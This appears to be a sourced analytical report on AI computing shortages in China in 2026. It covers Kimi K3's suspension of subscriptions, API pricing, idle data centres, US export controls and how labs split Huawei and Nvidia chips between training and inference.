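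Moonshot had a similar problem after it released Kimi K2.5. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) cites a report by the news outlet Jiemian that API quotas, which limit how many tokens a customer can use each minute, quickly tightened. Some companies committed to spending tens of millions of dollars, or paid in advance, to get priority, terms that a small start-up could hardly match. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (a month's subscription and contract income projected over a year) had just passed $100 million, so a single $20 million commitment would have been a large share of its business.

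Individual developers hit limits too. In *429 error*, a thread on Moonshot AI's developer forum, users of Kimi Code, the company's coding service, reported that the system refused their requests because it had received too many. Moonshot responded by letting subscribers to one of its middle plans run up to 30 requests at once. It also said that a five-hour allowance covers roughly 300 to 1,200 model calls. Those calls would be enough for seven to 30 of the 40-step coding tasks described earlier. That is plenty for a person who checks each result, but an agent running several tasks in parallel could use up the allowance well before the five hours ended.

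### The Kimi K3 suspension

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was the world's largest open-weight model, and its strong coding test results attracted attention far outside China. Within 48 hours, requests had exceeded the company's forecast and users were facing queues, interrupted tasks and slow replies, according to the Chaojujiao column *Kimi K3 was actually sold too cheaply* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

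Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions to new consumers on the evening of 19 July. It wrote on X that demand was "close to the limits of our current capacity", according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). In the same post, Moonshot wrote "our GPUs are feeling it", according to PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*.

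The company's Chinese statement, which Yang Liang (2026) reproduced in *Moonshot's Kimi: computing power is short*, made three commitments:

- Moonshot would devote all its existing computing power to current subscribers, whose benefits would not change.
- It would expand capacity at full speed and release new subscription places as chips became available, until sales returned to normal.
- It would sell future subscribers separate plans for the general Kimi apps and for Kimi Code, so that it could match computing power to use more precisely.

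The first commitment can't have been literally true if the API was still running. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) shows that the suspension covered only consumer subscriptions, and Moonshot was still listing K3 on its pay-as-you-go API. Sales to companies through the API made up more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue, according to Huxiu's *Kimi has just reached the top and already learned Anthropic's bad habits* (2026). The suspension therefore closed only the smaller part of its business to new customers.

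Existing subscribers kept their benefits, but those benefits already had tight limits. K3 was available only on plans costing 99 yuan a month or more, so people on the 49-yuan plan had to use an older model. A million-token context required the 199-yuan plan, or the 699-yuan plan for conversations in the Kimi app. Huxiu reported complaints that even the 699-yuan plan couldn't support heavy use of K3's teams of agents, so users had to buy extra allowance. K3 also tended to keep revising work that was nearly finished, which used more tokens.

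The planned split caused a second dispute. A customer who wanted both research tools and coding would have needed two subscriptions. Users could briefly see the new prices, which included Kimi Code plans at 99 and 299 yuan. Only the 299-yuan plan included the fast version of the model and the million-token context. By Huxiu's calculation, Moonshot would also have cut the coding allowance on the 699-yuan tier from 60 units to 40, which would have raised the price per unit by half.

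Moonshot withdrew the new plans and apologised for explaining them badly. Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026), dated 20 July, said that subscribers could keep, renew and upgrade their old plans, even if they had switched off automatic renewal. The new plans were not available "due to computing capacity constraints", and the company had no launch date. Moonshot was giving whatever capacity it could find to existing subscribers rather than trying to freeze total use, since an upgrade from the 199-yuan tier to the 699-yuan tier adds load just as a new subscriber does.

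The suspension lasted at least four days. Chaojujiao reported that new users still couldn't subscribe on 23 July. Moonshot had promised to reopen sales in batches, so they may not have resumed all at once.

It is also unclear how much of the demand came from abroad. Moonshot's statement gave no breakdown by country, but the company made the announcement on X as well as on Chinese social media, and ABC News described a problem serving users both in China and abroad. If foreign developers caused much of the surge, Chinese consumers who couldn't subscribe were competing with them for the same chips. The suspension would then be better evidence of Moonshot's success overseas than of how much AI people in China use.

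Moonshot could also relieve the pressure by releasing K3's parameters, which it did on 27 July. They take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that releasing them would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" at other companies (*China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). But holding the model in memory takes at least 12 Nvidia H200s, so people whose subscription requests failed couldn't run it at home and had to wait for Moonshot or find a cloud company that offered K3.

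### Rate limits on K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot again had trouble with a new model, K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on 24 October and apologised two days later because subscribers had hit rate limits and used up their allowances unnecessarily. The company accepted the blame and said it should have fixed the problem sooner, according to Phoenix Tech's *Kimi apologises for rate limits on K3.1 Pro* (2026).

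Moonshot gave each subscriber back a quarter of the monthly allowance, or about a week's use. It also changed the model's settings to reduce unnecessary calls to sub-agents (helper agents that the main one starts) and to shorten its output. Some of the load had therefore come from wasteful software, which the company could fix without more chips. Returning a week's allowance to every subscriber would also have been risky if Moonshot had no spare capacity. The October limits look milder than those in July, when the company stopped accepting new customers.

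### Higher prices and off-peak discounts

K3 cost much more than Moonshot's earlier models. Huxiu gives API prices of $3 per million input tokens, more than three times the K2.6 price, and $15 per million output tokens, nearly four times the K2.6 price. Phoenix Tech's *Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions three days after release* (2026) lists the prices per million tokens as 20 yuan for new input, 2 yuan for cached input and 100 yuan for output.

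Scarce chips are only one possible reason for the price increase. K3 uses 3.2 times as many parameters for each token as K2 did. If K2.6 was about the same size as K2, most of the increase may reflect the extra computing each token needs. Moonshot also had room to charge more because K3 was competing with expensive American models. The testing company Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $0.94 on K3 and $1.04 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

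These prices mainly affect the use of agents. At K3's rates, the short chat answer from the same example costs about 0.05 yuan, while the 40-step coding task costs about 5 yuan, even with most of its input in the cache. Users can avoid much of this expense by choosing a smaller model. The same coding task costs about 0.12 yuan on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. A price rise on a flagship model can push people towards a weaker model without stopping them from using AI.

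DeepSeek has used time-of-day pricing twice. In late February 2025, soon after it reopened API sales, it offered discounts of 50% to 75% between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time. It ended the discounts that September. Under the scheme it introduced in August 2026, it charges twice as much during 35 working hours a week as during the other 133 hours.

Peak demand alone doesn't explain the August increase. Off-peak, V4 Flash output cost $0.66 per million tokens, more than twice the previous rate of $0.28. If DeepSeek had only wanted to move work out of busy hours, it could have left the off-peak price unchanged. A general shortage of chips or the improved model could explain a rise at all hours.

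### What cloud companies say about chip supply

Big cloud companies can ration customers without announcing it, by accepting fewer orders or taking longer to fill them, so their statements to investors are useful evidence. In November 2023 Alibaba cancelled a plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed US export controls, which it said "may materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers, as Lim reported.

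In November 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that the company couldn't install servers as fast as customer orders were growing. Its cloud revenue still rose by about a third from a year earlier. Tencent said the same month that the limited supply of AI chips had held back its cloud revenue, and that it would spend less on equipment in 2025 than planned.

Executives have a reason to blame supply, because a shortage implies strong demand for their products. Tencent's reduced spending makes its explanation more believable, since a company with eager customers and plenty of money would normally buy more equipment if it could. ByteDance, which has the largest AI traffic in China, is privately owned and doesn't hold quarterly earnings calls, so it has made no equivalent statement.

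Large internet companies also use their chips to run their own apps, which they can put ahead of outside customers. A shortage at Tencent might therefore slow down a manufacturer that rents computing power from Tencent's cloud well before anyone using a Tencent chatbot notices.

### Free chatbots and paid agents

Doubao, the largest chatbot covered here, added paid tiers in May 2026 at prices from 68 to 500 yuan. It had 345 million monthly users by then, according to headlines listed alongside National Business Daily's *Moonshot's Kimi says computing power is short* (2026). The newspaper attributed the move to Doubao's computing costs. Charging for extra features is a milder form of rationing than closing registration, and ByteDance might have done it even with plentiful chips, because it wants to earn money from its users.

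Companies rarely need to turn away ordinary chatbot users, probably because short text chats use relatively little computing power. If all 345 million people asked Doubao ten short questions every day, at 700 tokens each, they would use 2.4 trillion tokens a day, just over 1% of the 180 trillion that Doubao's models processed in June 2026. At 2,000 output tokens a second per chip, writing the answers would take about 10,000 chips, before any allowance for peak hours. Real chats can be longer, and images, voice and video would add to the load. Even so, a company short of chips can save far more computing power by limiting a small number of agents than by limiting millions of casual users.

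Computing shortages can still affect free users. DeepSeek's chatbot failed often in early 2025, when the company suddenly had users all over the world and limited hardware to serve them. Companies can also give free users a smaller model or shorter answers without telling them, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. Kimi openly limited its best model to people who paid at least 99 yuan a month.

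### Limits at American companies

American companies, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, have used many of the same measures.

| Date | Company | Measure | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Stopped selling ChatGPT Plus to new customers | Sales resumed after about four weeks |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Limited image generation in ChatGPT | Temporary rate limits, with a delayed launch for free users |
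| August 2025 | Anthropic | Added weekly limits to its paid Claude plans | On top of limits that reset every five hours; the company expected them to affect under 5% of subscribers |

In the first case, which closely resembles the K3 suspension, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers but kept serving existing ones when demand exceeded its capacity just after it announced new features. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's GPUs were "melting" under demand for images, much as Moonshot later said its own were "feeling it".

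Anthropic's weekly limits resemble the restrictions on Chinese coding plans. The company introduced them because some subscribers were running its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock and others were sharing or reselling accounts. A fixed monthly fee gives people little reason to use fewer tokens, so companies need to cap heavy use even when they have enough chips for everyone else. An allowance like Kimi Code's is therefore weak evidence of a chip shortage.

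Suspending sales is stronger evidence, because a company that turns away paying customers gives up revenue. DeepSeek suspended sales for nearly three weeks in 2025, Zhipu restricted them in January 2026, and Moonshot suspended them in July. The table has only a few American examples, all from before the surge in agents in spring 2026 raised demand for computing power in both countries, so it can't show whether Chinese companies now turn away customers more often than their rivals.

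## Are export controls the cause of the shortages?

US export controls are probably the main reason China can't get more advanced AI chips, but they don't explain the whole shortage. Many Chinese data centres are partly idle while the big AI companies badly need more capacity. Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai data centre executive, told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. If the idle machines could run the AI companies' workloads, lifting the controls would change little.

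### How much computing power is idle?

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI data centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to *500 intelligent computing centres nationwide* (Liu, 2026). The table's entry for the western centre with 1,000 chips comes from *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* (Irene and Nick, ChinaTalk) and *China's computing surplus is a false problem* (Guancha, 2026). The other figures come from Liu.

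| Origin of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT, a state research institute | Hours of chip time used in 2025, as a share of hours supplied | 36.8% |
| Inspur, a server maker | Average use of computing power at AI data centres | about 30% |
| Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper | A western centre with about 1,000 chips | under 50% of racks filled, under 30% of installed capacity used |
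| An unnamed western computing park | A new building for 100,000 Chinese chips | under 20% of racks filled |
| Alibaba's chief executive | Chips in Alibaba's cloud | almost none idle |

The western centre used less than 15% of its planned capacity, but more than half of its racks had no servers in them. Empty racks waste building space, but they contain no chips that could serve anyone and may even be a sign that chips are scarce.

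CAICT's figure is the most useful because it measures chip time. CAICT counted 3.8 billion chip-hours supplied and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8%. The supply equals about 434,000 chips running all year, far fewer than China has, since Huawei alone says it shipped 805,000 in 2025. The count therefore probably leaves out most of the chips that large internet companies own, and 36.8% is not a national average.

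Some of that idle time is also unavoidable, because services need spare capacity for busy hours. Raising the utilization of CAICT's pool from 36.8% to 59%, the ceiling in the earlier example of peak load, would be equivalent to adding about 95,000 chips. But Huawei may make more than ten times that many in 2026, and many of the idle chips are probably old or slow.

The bank JPMorgan cited a more dramatic estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle. Guancha objects that this figure mixes AI centres with ordinary ones for websites and storage. The figure may also be old, because Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* attributes a similar 80% to local media reports about newly built capacity during an earlier glut.

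### Why local governments kept building

Liu blames the way officials measure success. Local governments report investment, racks and theoretical computing power to their superiors, while AI companies care about reliability and the cost of a million tokens. A centre can meet every official target without having a customer. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their current five-year plans. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties winning investment from major cities.

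According to Guancha, local governments also misjudged demand when they planned many of these projects in 2023 and 2024. They expected companies to train their own models, but most needed inference or small adjustments to existing ones. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) attributes part of the vacancy to the industry's history of serving many small customers before AI companies began renting whole buildings.

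Most of this waste would have occurred without US controls. The controls contributed indirectly, because Beijing responded to them by making self-reliance in computing a national goal, and local officials turned that goal into construction projects.

### Chip type, time of day and location

Zheng described three mismatches between the computing power that China has and what customers want:

- **Chip type.** Training needs large clusters, while inference can use small groups of chips. Chips also differ in speed, software and connections.
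- **Time of day.** Capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at other times, and data centres don't vary their prices enough to even out the load.
- **Location.** Places with cheap power lack customers, and places with customers lack power.

The location mismatch alone would add little delay to a chatbot's responses. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while DeepSeek's users waited a median of 277 milliseconds for their first token. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes more practical obstacles in the west, including too little fibre, high transmission costs and a shortage of skilled staff. Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city close to Beijing with cheap power, has attracted so many AI companies that its operating and planned data centres total 12.5 gigawatts, according to Liu.

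The time mismatch affects every country, and the chips it leaves idle are not surplus. Chip type matters most here, because a service that needs fast memory or a large cluster can't get either from hundreds of scattered older servers.

### Why mixed chips are hard to pool

Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, while Huawei's chips use a different set called CANN. To move a model from CUDA to CANN, engineers have to rewrite the routines that do most of the arithmetic, tune them for the new chip's memory and check that the answers haven't changed. Other Chinese chip designers have their own tools, so engineers have to repeat this work for each one. Guancha argues that most Chinese chips can run the models but can't match CUDA's efficiency, and that 1,000 poorly connected chips may do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones.

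Combining different chips in one machine is harder still. If an operator splits each layer of a model equally between a chip with a speed of 1 and another with a speed of 0.4, the faster chip has to wait for the slower one at every step, so the pair runs at 0.8 instead of 1.4. The operator can avoid this by putting a full copy of the model on each type of chip and dividing users between them, but then each type needs enough memory for the whole model and software tuned for it.

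Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, likewise attributes the idle lower-tier capacity to incompatible software, poor coordination and weak scheduling. The controls are partly responsible for this, because without them Chinese companies would probably have bought far more Nvidia chips and had fewer systems to reconcile. DeepSeek's Ascend service shows that good engineers can overcome the software problem for one model on one chip, but a small county data centre can't easily do the same.

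### Beijing's remedies

China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has reviewed the data centre sector and tightened approval of new projects. *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026) reports that developers must now get customers to agree to buy computing power before they build, and that local governments can't take part in smaller projects. The Strategist adds that data centres must reach at least 60% utilisation and that cities whose existing centres are below 50% should not build new large ones.

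The government also wants to connect the centres into a national computing network. The industry ministry is working with the three state telecoms companies on a planned service to pool and sell spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. Balavadze gives 2028 as the target for making the systems work together. CGTN reported that the planning commission expects investment in the network and related fields to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a far lower figure, $295 billion, for the cost of a national data centre grid built mostly with Chinese chips. The larger total presumably includes a lot of other infrastructure.

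By July 2026 officials had connected 1.45 million of China's 2.45 million petaflops of AI computing power to a national monitoring and scheduling platform, according to *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, an anonymous summary of official data. The connected capacity equals roughly 1.5 million H100s in arithmetic speed. But connected chips can still lack customers or compatible software. Estimates of utilisation were still around 30% in September, no better than the top of the 20% to 30% range that Balavadze gave in February. Construction has also continued, and the western city of Qingyang began a 5.1 billion yuan project in July.

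### Power and money

A lack of electricity explains very little of the shortage. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and report that developers there routinely finish 100-megawatt sites in under a year. Even if Huawei delivers all 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, they would need only about 2.1 gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) presents power as China's main strength in AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a plan to use data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power. Data centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen strain local grids, but companies can build elsewhere.

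Cheap power can't make up for scarce chips either. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the cost of a 400-megawatt AI data centre over three years.

Money is a more plausible limit, at least for start-ups. At September's price, 10,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost over 2.5 billion yuan, or about $370 million. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had only just passed $100 million early in the year. Start-ups can rent chips instead, but suppliers may prefer customers who can commit for several years. Still, lenders should be willing to finance a chip that can earn back its price within months, so limited capital probably explains which companies get chips better than why chips are scarce.

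Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested a combined $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and for the first time on record all three spent more cash than they brought in. This spending suggests that they would buy more advanced chips if they could, though money could become a constraint later if they keep up this pace.

### The glut that turned into a shortage

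The history of rents suggests that export controls alone do not explain the shortages. The United States has restricted H100 sales to China since 2022, yet during the glut that followed the building boom, the monthly rent for an H100 server in China fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000, according to Introl. With eight chips in a server, the lower figure is about $1.80 per chip per hour, close to the $1.70 rate for one-year H100 leases before they rose in 2026. In 2025 TechSpot described idle data centres alongside a shortage of suitable chips.

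The controls were in place throughout, so something else must have turned a renter's market into a shortage. The best candidate is the growth of agents. Xie Rendong, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, told the Shanghai conference that demand for computing power was growing three times as fast as supply. Xie's business sells computing power and benefits from that claim, but the tenfold growth in Doubao's token use makes it believable.

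Demand also rose outside China. By June 2026 H100 leases had risen to $2.35 an hour, and rent for Nvidia's newer B200 was set to rise from $2.63 to $5.10, according to CFi's *B200 rents jump 94% as AI computing shortage continues* (2026). All on-demand capacity had sold out, and a buyer of 1,000 GPUs faced a wait of 12 to 15 months. American companies, which face no export controls, have also had to limit use, and the memory shortage is worldwide. So Chinese services would probably have had some trouble in 2026 even with free access to Nvidia's chips.

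But the worldwide shortage affects Chinese companies more than American ones, which share in most of Nvidia's output. That output is about 20 times that of all Chinese designers combined. China's shortage began when demand rose suddenly, and the controls are part of the reason supply is so slow to catch up.

### Rents and black-market prices since November

The remote access rule of November 2026 was close to an experiment, because it made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad while demand from everyone else stayed roughly the same. Within weeks, rents on multi-year contracts abroad fell by 30% to 40%, according to MyDrivers' *GPU stocks pile up and rents fall more than 30%* (2026). *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s they had meant for data centres serving Chinese companies.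 The president of one marketplace said the rule directly caused the surge in offers.

The drop is strong evidence that Chinese companies had been renting a lot of capacity at market prices and would have continued, but it doesn't prove that the rule caused all of it. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut that is testing assumptions about overall demand for Nvidia's chips, and new supply may have added to it. Nvidia had also begun restricting its partners before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that partners had to get at least 51% of their business from customers outside China.

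The rule allows small amounts of rental without a licence. Some suppliers have since gone further than the rule and won't sell chips to cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

MyDrivers cites an industry estimate that rental abroad met up to a quarter of China's demand for AI computing, close to the Institute for Progress's figure of 23%. Replacing that 23%, or about 640,000 H100-equivalents, would take nearly three-quarters of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But the rule came too late to have caused the shortages Chinese services already had in July.

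Downing reported that a rack of B300s reached $2.8 million on China's black market in early November, but racks hold different numbers of chips, so it is hard to calculate a premium from this price. The several-fold premium that Reuters reported for HBM on China's grey market is easier to interpret. The worldwide shortage raises prices both in China and abroad, so the gap between them comes mainly from trade barriers. If HBM costs three times as much in China as abroad, those barriers account for about two-thirds of the Chinese price. If it costs five times as much, they account for four-fifths.

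These are shares of a price, not of the shortage. They include smugglers' profits, compensation for the risk of getting caught, and the cost of stacks that break when workshops remove them. A desperate buyer may pay five times the normal price for a few hundred units, but that doesn't show how many companies would buy at the normal price. Even so, local overbuilding or a lack of customers doesn't easily explain such premiums.

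The controls also make ordinary computing more expensive. According to an analysis by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, restricted access to the best GPUs is the most critical cost burden for China's AI data centres (reported in Nuying Huang, 2026, *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*).

### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

Chinese companies wanted licensed H200s but received few. Nvidia had expected Chinese customers to order more than a million, according to a Financial Times report that Balavadze cites. Chinese customs blocked the chips early in the year, and officials told companies to buy them only when strictly necessary. Large internet companies took the small numbers that Beijing later allowed in, while about 600,000 more were reportedly still in Hong Kong.

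Beijing's restrictions were the main limit on H200 imports for much of 2026. Washington's conditions contributed to the delay, and Beijing was cautious partly because it feared losing the supply later, a fear that Nvidia's halt in November made look reasonable. But Beijing also wanted to protect domestic chipmakers, and it might have limited imports even if Washington had promised never to interfere.

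### What would change without the controls?

If the US lifted all its controls in December 2026, Chinese companies could return to the rental market within weeks. Data centre operators in Southeast Asia already have the chips and are looking for customers. Renting them would most directly help with training and serving foreign users, but it would also let companies use more of their chips in China for Chinese users.

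Large new purchases would take longer. Chinese buyers would have to compete for Nvidia's output, and their renewed demand would probably bring back the long waits. Even so, a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, twice what all Chinese designers will make. Huawei could buy HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix and order logic dies from TSMC, which, as Garcia Herrero notes, now needs a licence to make advanced chips designed in China. Both supplies would be slow to arrive because memory is scarce worldwide and the best factories are busy.

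The benefit of lifting US export controls would also depend on Beijing, which could keep limiting Nvidia imports to protect domestic chipmakers. The plan for a national grid built mostly with Chinese chips suggests that it would.

The table gives a rough maximum for the computing power that each obstacle keeps from Chinese companies.

| Obstacle | Maximum effect | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of the chips in CAICT's count | about 95,000 chips of unknown speed | Local planning, fragmented software |
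| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 H100-equivalents | Beijing's import limits |
| Loss of chips rented abroad | 640,000 H100-equivalents | US remote access rule |
| Lack of HBM for Huawei | about 3 million H100-equivalents | US controls on memory, worldwide shortage |

The last figure assumes that Huawei could buy unlimited HBM and use every advanced wafer in China for AI chips, so the real effect is much smaller. The rows also overlap, since a company with plenty of H200s would rent fewer chips abroad. Even so, the two obstacles that US rules create are much larger than the idle capacity in CAICT's count, and the table leaves out Nvidia's best chips, which China can't legally import.

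Nobody has measured the size of the shortage, so the percentage caused by export controls can't be calculated. Liu estimates that China needs at least 4.2 million Chinese-made AI chips in 2026 and can make 2.6 million, a gap of about 40%, but doesn't explain how demand would change with price. The supply figure also implies only about three chips per advanced wafer, compared with 15 or more in the yield example for Ascend chips. Demand for tokens is growing so fast that a company could use all the capacity from a large chip delivery within months and report a shortage again. The evidence suggests that US controls cause most of the scarcity of advanced chips, and that Beijing's import limits account for a substantial part of it in 2026. It can't show how much removing the controls would reduce a given service's slow replies or registration closures.

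## Do the controls limit adoption as much as frontier training?

US export controls probably limit the training of frontier models in China more than they limit everyday use of AI. Huawei's chips are further behind Nvidia's in training than in inference, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together. The difference between the controls' effects on training and on use is much smaller for coding agents and for services abroad. Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because developers now use a lot of inference to train their models.

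### Why everyday use might suffer less

Inference can run at separate sites and on older chips, and a small model is often good enough. Huawei's software is also more ready for inference than for training. For similar reasons, Somala argued in 2025 that the controls had restricted inference much less than training.

Each site still has to be fairly large, because serving a big mixture-of-experts model takes many chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, considers a supernode of 384 Ascends about the right size for serving DeepSeek V4. A company could install such supernodes in dozens of cities and send each request to any of them. It would struggle to train a frontier model that way, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange updates, and one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

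Older chips remain useful, but less so than Somala expected. Chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic speed while generating tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training, because they spend most of the time waiting for data from memory. Somala therefore estimated that a chip one generation old could deliver 60% to 70% of the newest generation's inference performance. But Nvidia has since raised memory bandwidth too, and an H100 has only 42% of the bandwidth of a B300.

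Old chips also use more electricity per token. Cunningham estimates that an Ascend 910C uses about three times as much as a 950DT. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that Nvidia's cards could be written off over five years but Huawei's over three at most, according to Phoenix Tech's *Record of Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). Electricity is a small part of the cost of a Chinese AI data centre, so a company short of chips would probably keep its old ones running anyway.

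Small models are good enough for much routine work, and DeepSeek already sells them cheaply. Liang said that cutting prices further would add very little demand because everyone could already afford the models. If he is right, price keeps few people from using DeepSeek's models, and cheaper tokens may increase use less than the spread of agents suggests. But he was describing July 2026 prices, which DeepSeek raised in August.

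The evidence on software is more divided. Shan and Patel describe Huawei's software as mature. Epoch AI had earlier called Chinese chip software bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expected developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Both assessments could be right about different workloads. DeepSeek's live service shows that the software can handle large-scale inference, but there is less evidence on training.

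Cunningham compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, a current top chip.

| Basis of comparison | Number of 950DTs that match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Arithmetic speed | about 5 |
| Inference in practice | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Frontier training in practice | 8 to 10 |

By these ratios, the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 could do as much inference as about 100,000 GB300s, but only as much training as 32,000 to 40,000. The last two rows come from Cunningham's model of the hardware, not from side-by-side tests. In DeepSeek's charts for V4.1 Flash, the slightly older B200 has at most 2.8 times the decode performance of the 950DT, so the inference figure looks reasonable.

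### Why everyday use might suffer as much

It isn't clear that inference needs new chips faster than training does. A service has to keep running its model, and every new user or agent adds to the load, but efficiency savings have absorbed much of the growth in demand. Individual training runs end, but laboratories rarely stop training. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model, by Cunningham's estimate, because developers first test designs and data on smaller versions. The runs are also getting larger. The record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year, according to Epoch AI.

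Inference also depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component Huawei is shortest of, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates tokens. But training needs HBM too. Huawei designed its 950DT chip for both, and the food delivery company Meituan said memory was the main bottleneck when it trained a large model on Chinese chips.

AI services have also found ways to use less HBM. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that the Shanghai company designed its new M4 model to keep its KV cache on solid-state drives. MiniMax says M4 produces 1,589 tokens a second on each Huawei 950DT, as many as rival models produce on each Nvidia GB300. Because the comparison is between different models, it is better evidence about M4's design than about Huawei's chip.

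Every chip that serves users is unavailable for training. This trade-off is significant for a chip that does both well, such as the H200, but not for the H20, which is good at decode but would add little to training.

The number of chips each job needs suggests that the controls limit frontier training more than adoption. Liang said the world's largest models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, and that training one would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s. American laboratories don't publish the size of their models, so the 800 billion is Liang's guess. The table compares his chip estimate with others, measured in chips about as fast as an Ascend 950.

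| Job | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Give 600 million workers 1 million tokens a day each, in the most favourable case with V4.1 Flash | 18,000 |
| Train a model the size of Kimi K3 in 90 days | 27,000 |
| Train a model with 800 billion active parameters | 200,000 |
| Process 500 trillion tokens a day, middle estimate | 291,000 |

At the speed Cunningham estimates for the 950DT, 200,000 chips would need about three months to train the 800-billion-parameter model on 35 trillion tokens. If that final run took a fifth of the project's computing, the whole project would occupy about 240,000 chips for a year. One laboratory would need almost as many chips as the middle estimate for all of China's language-model inference. The inference estimate could be several times too high or too low, but several Chinese laboratories would also want to train such models at the same time.

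### How inference became part of training

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A test or another model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it takes most of the total time. Writing synthetic training data is also inference.

During reinforcement learning, separate groups of chips can produce the model's attempts, because each attempt is independent. Only parameter updates need a tightly connected cluster. Ascend chips can therefore do much of this work even if they are poor at pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. A company can also use its serving chips for reinforcement learning at night, when it gets fewer requests.

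This overlap means a shortage of inference chips slows the development of new models. Somala expected the effect to grow as AI systems began to do research, since more inference would let a laboratory run more of them at once. Limits on training also eventually affect users. A company that can't train a better coding model will have fewer customers for its coding agent, even if it has enough chips to serve more.

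### How companies divide their chips

Many Chinese companies seem to use Ascend chips for serving and keep Nvidia chips for training. By July 2026, Chinese suppliers held more than half of the country's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training, according to Li (2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Cunningham reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent don't publish how they divide their chips between training and serving, so the evidence comes mostly from smaller companies.

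The division makes good use of scarce Nvidia chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 GB300s and 3,000 950DTs, and that matching one GB300 takes three 950DTs in inference and nine in training.

| Division of chips | Inference, in GB300s | Training, in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend for serving, Nvidia for training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia for serving, Ascend for training | 1,000 | 333 |

The company serves its users equally well in both cases, but gets three times as much training done in the first. Adding an Ascend chip to a serving cluster can therefore help training by freeing an Nvidia chip. Companies can also choose how to split a chip shortage between training and serving. Moonshot turned away new subscribers in July 2026, but it could instead have taken chips from its researchers, if enough of those chips were suitable for serving.

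This division can change quickly. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. By July 2026, it had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham calculated that these could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's inference at the time and much of its reinforcement learning. Training a model as large as the ones Liang described would take more than ten times as many chips.

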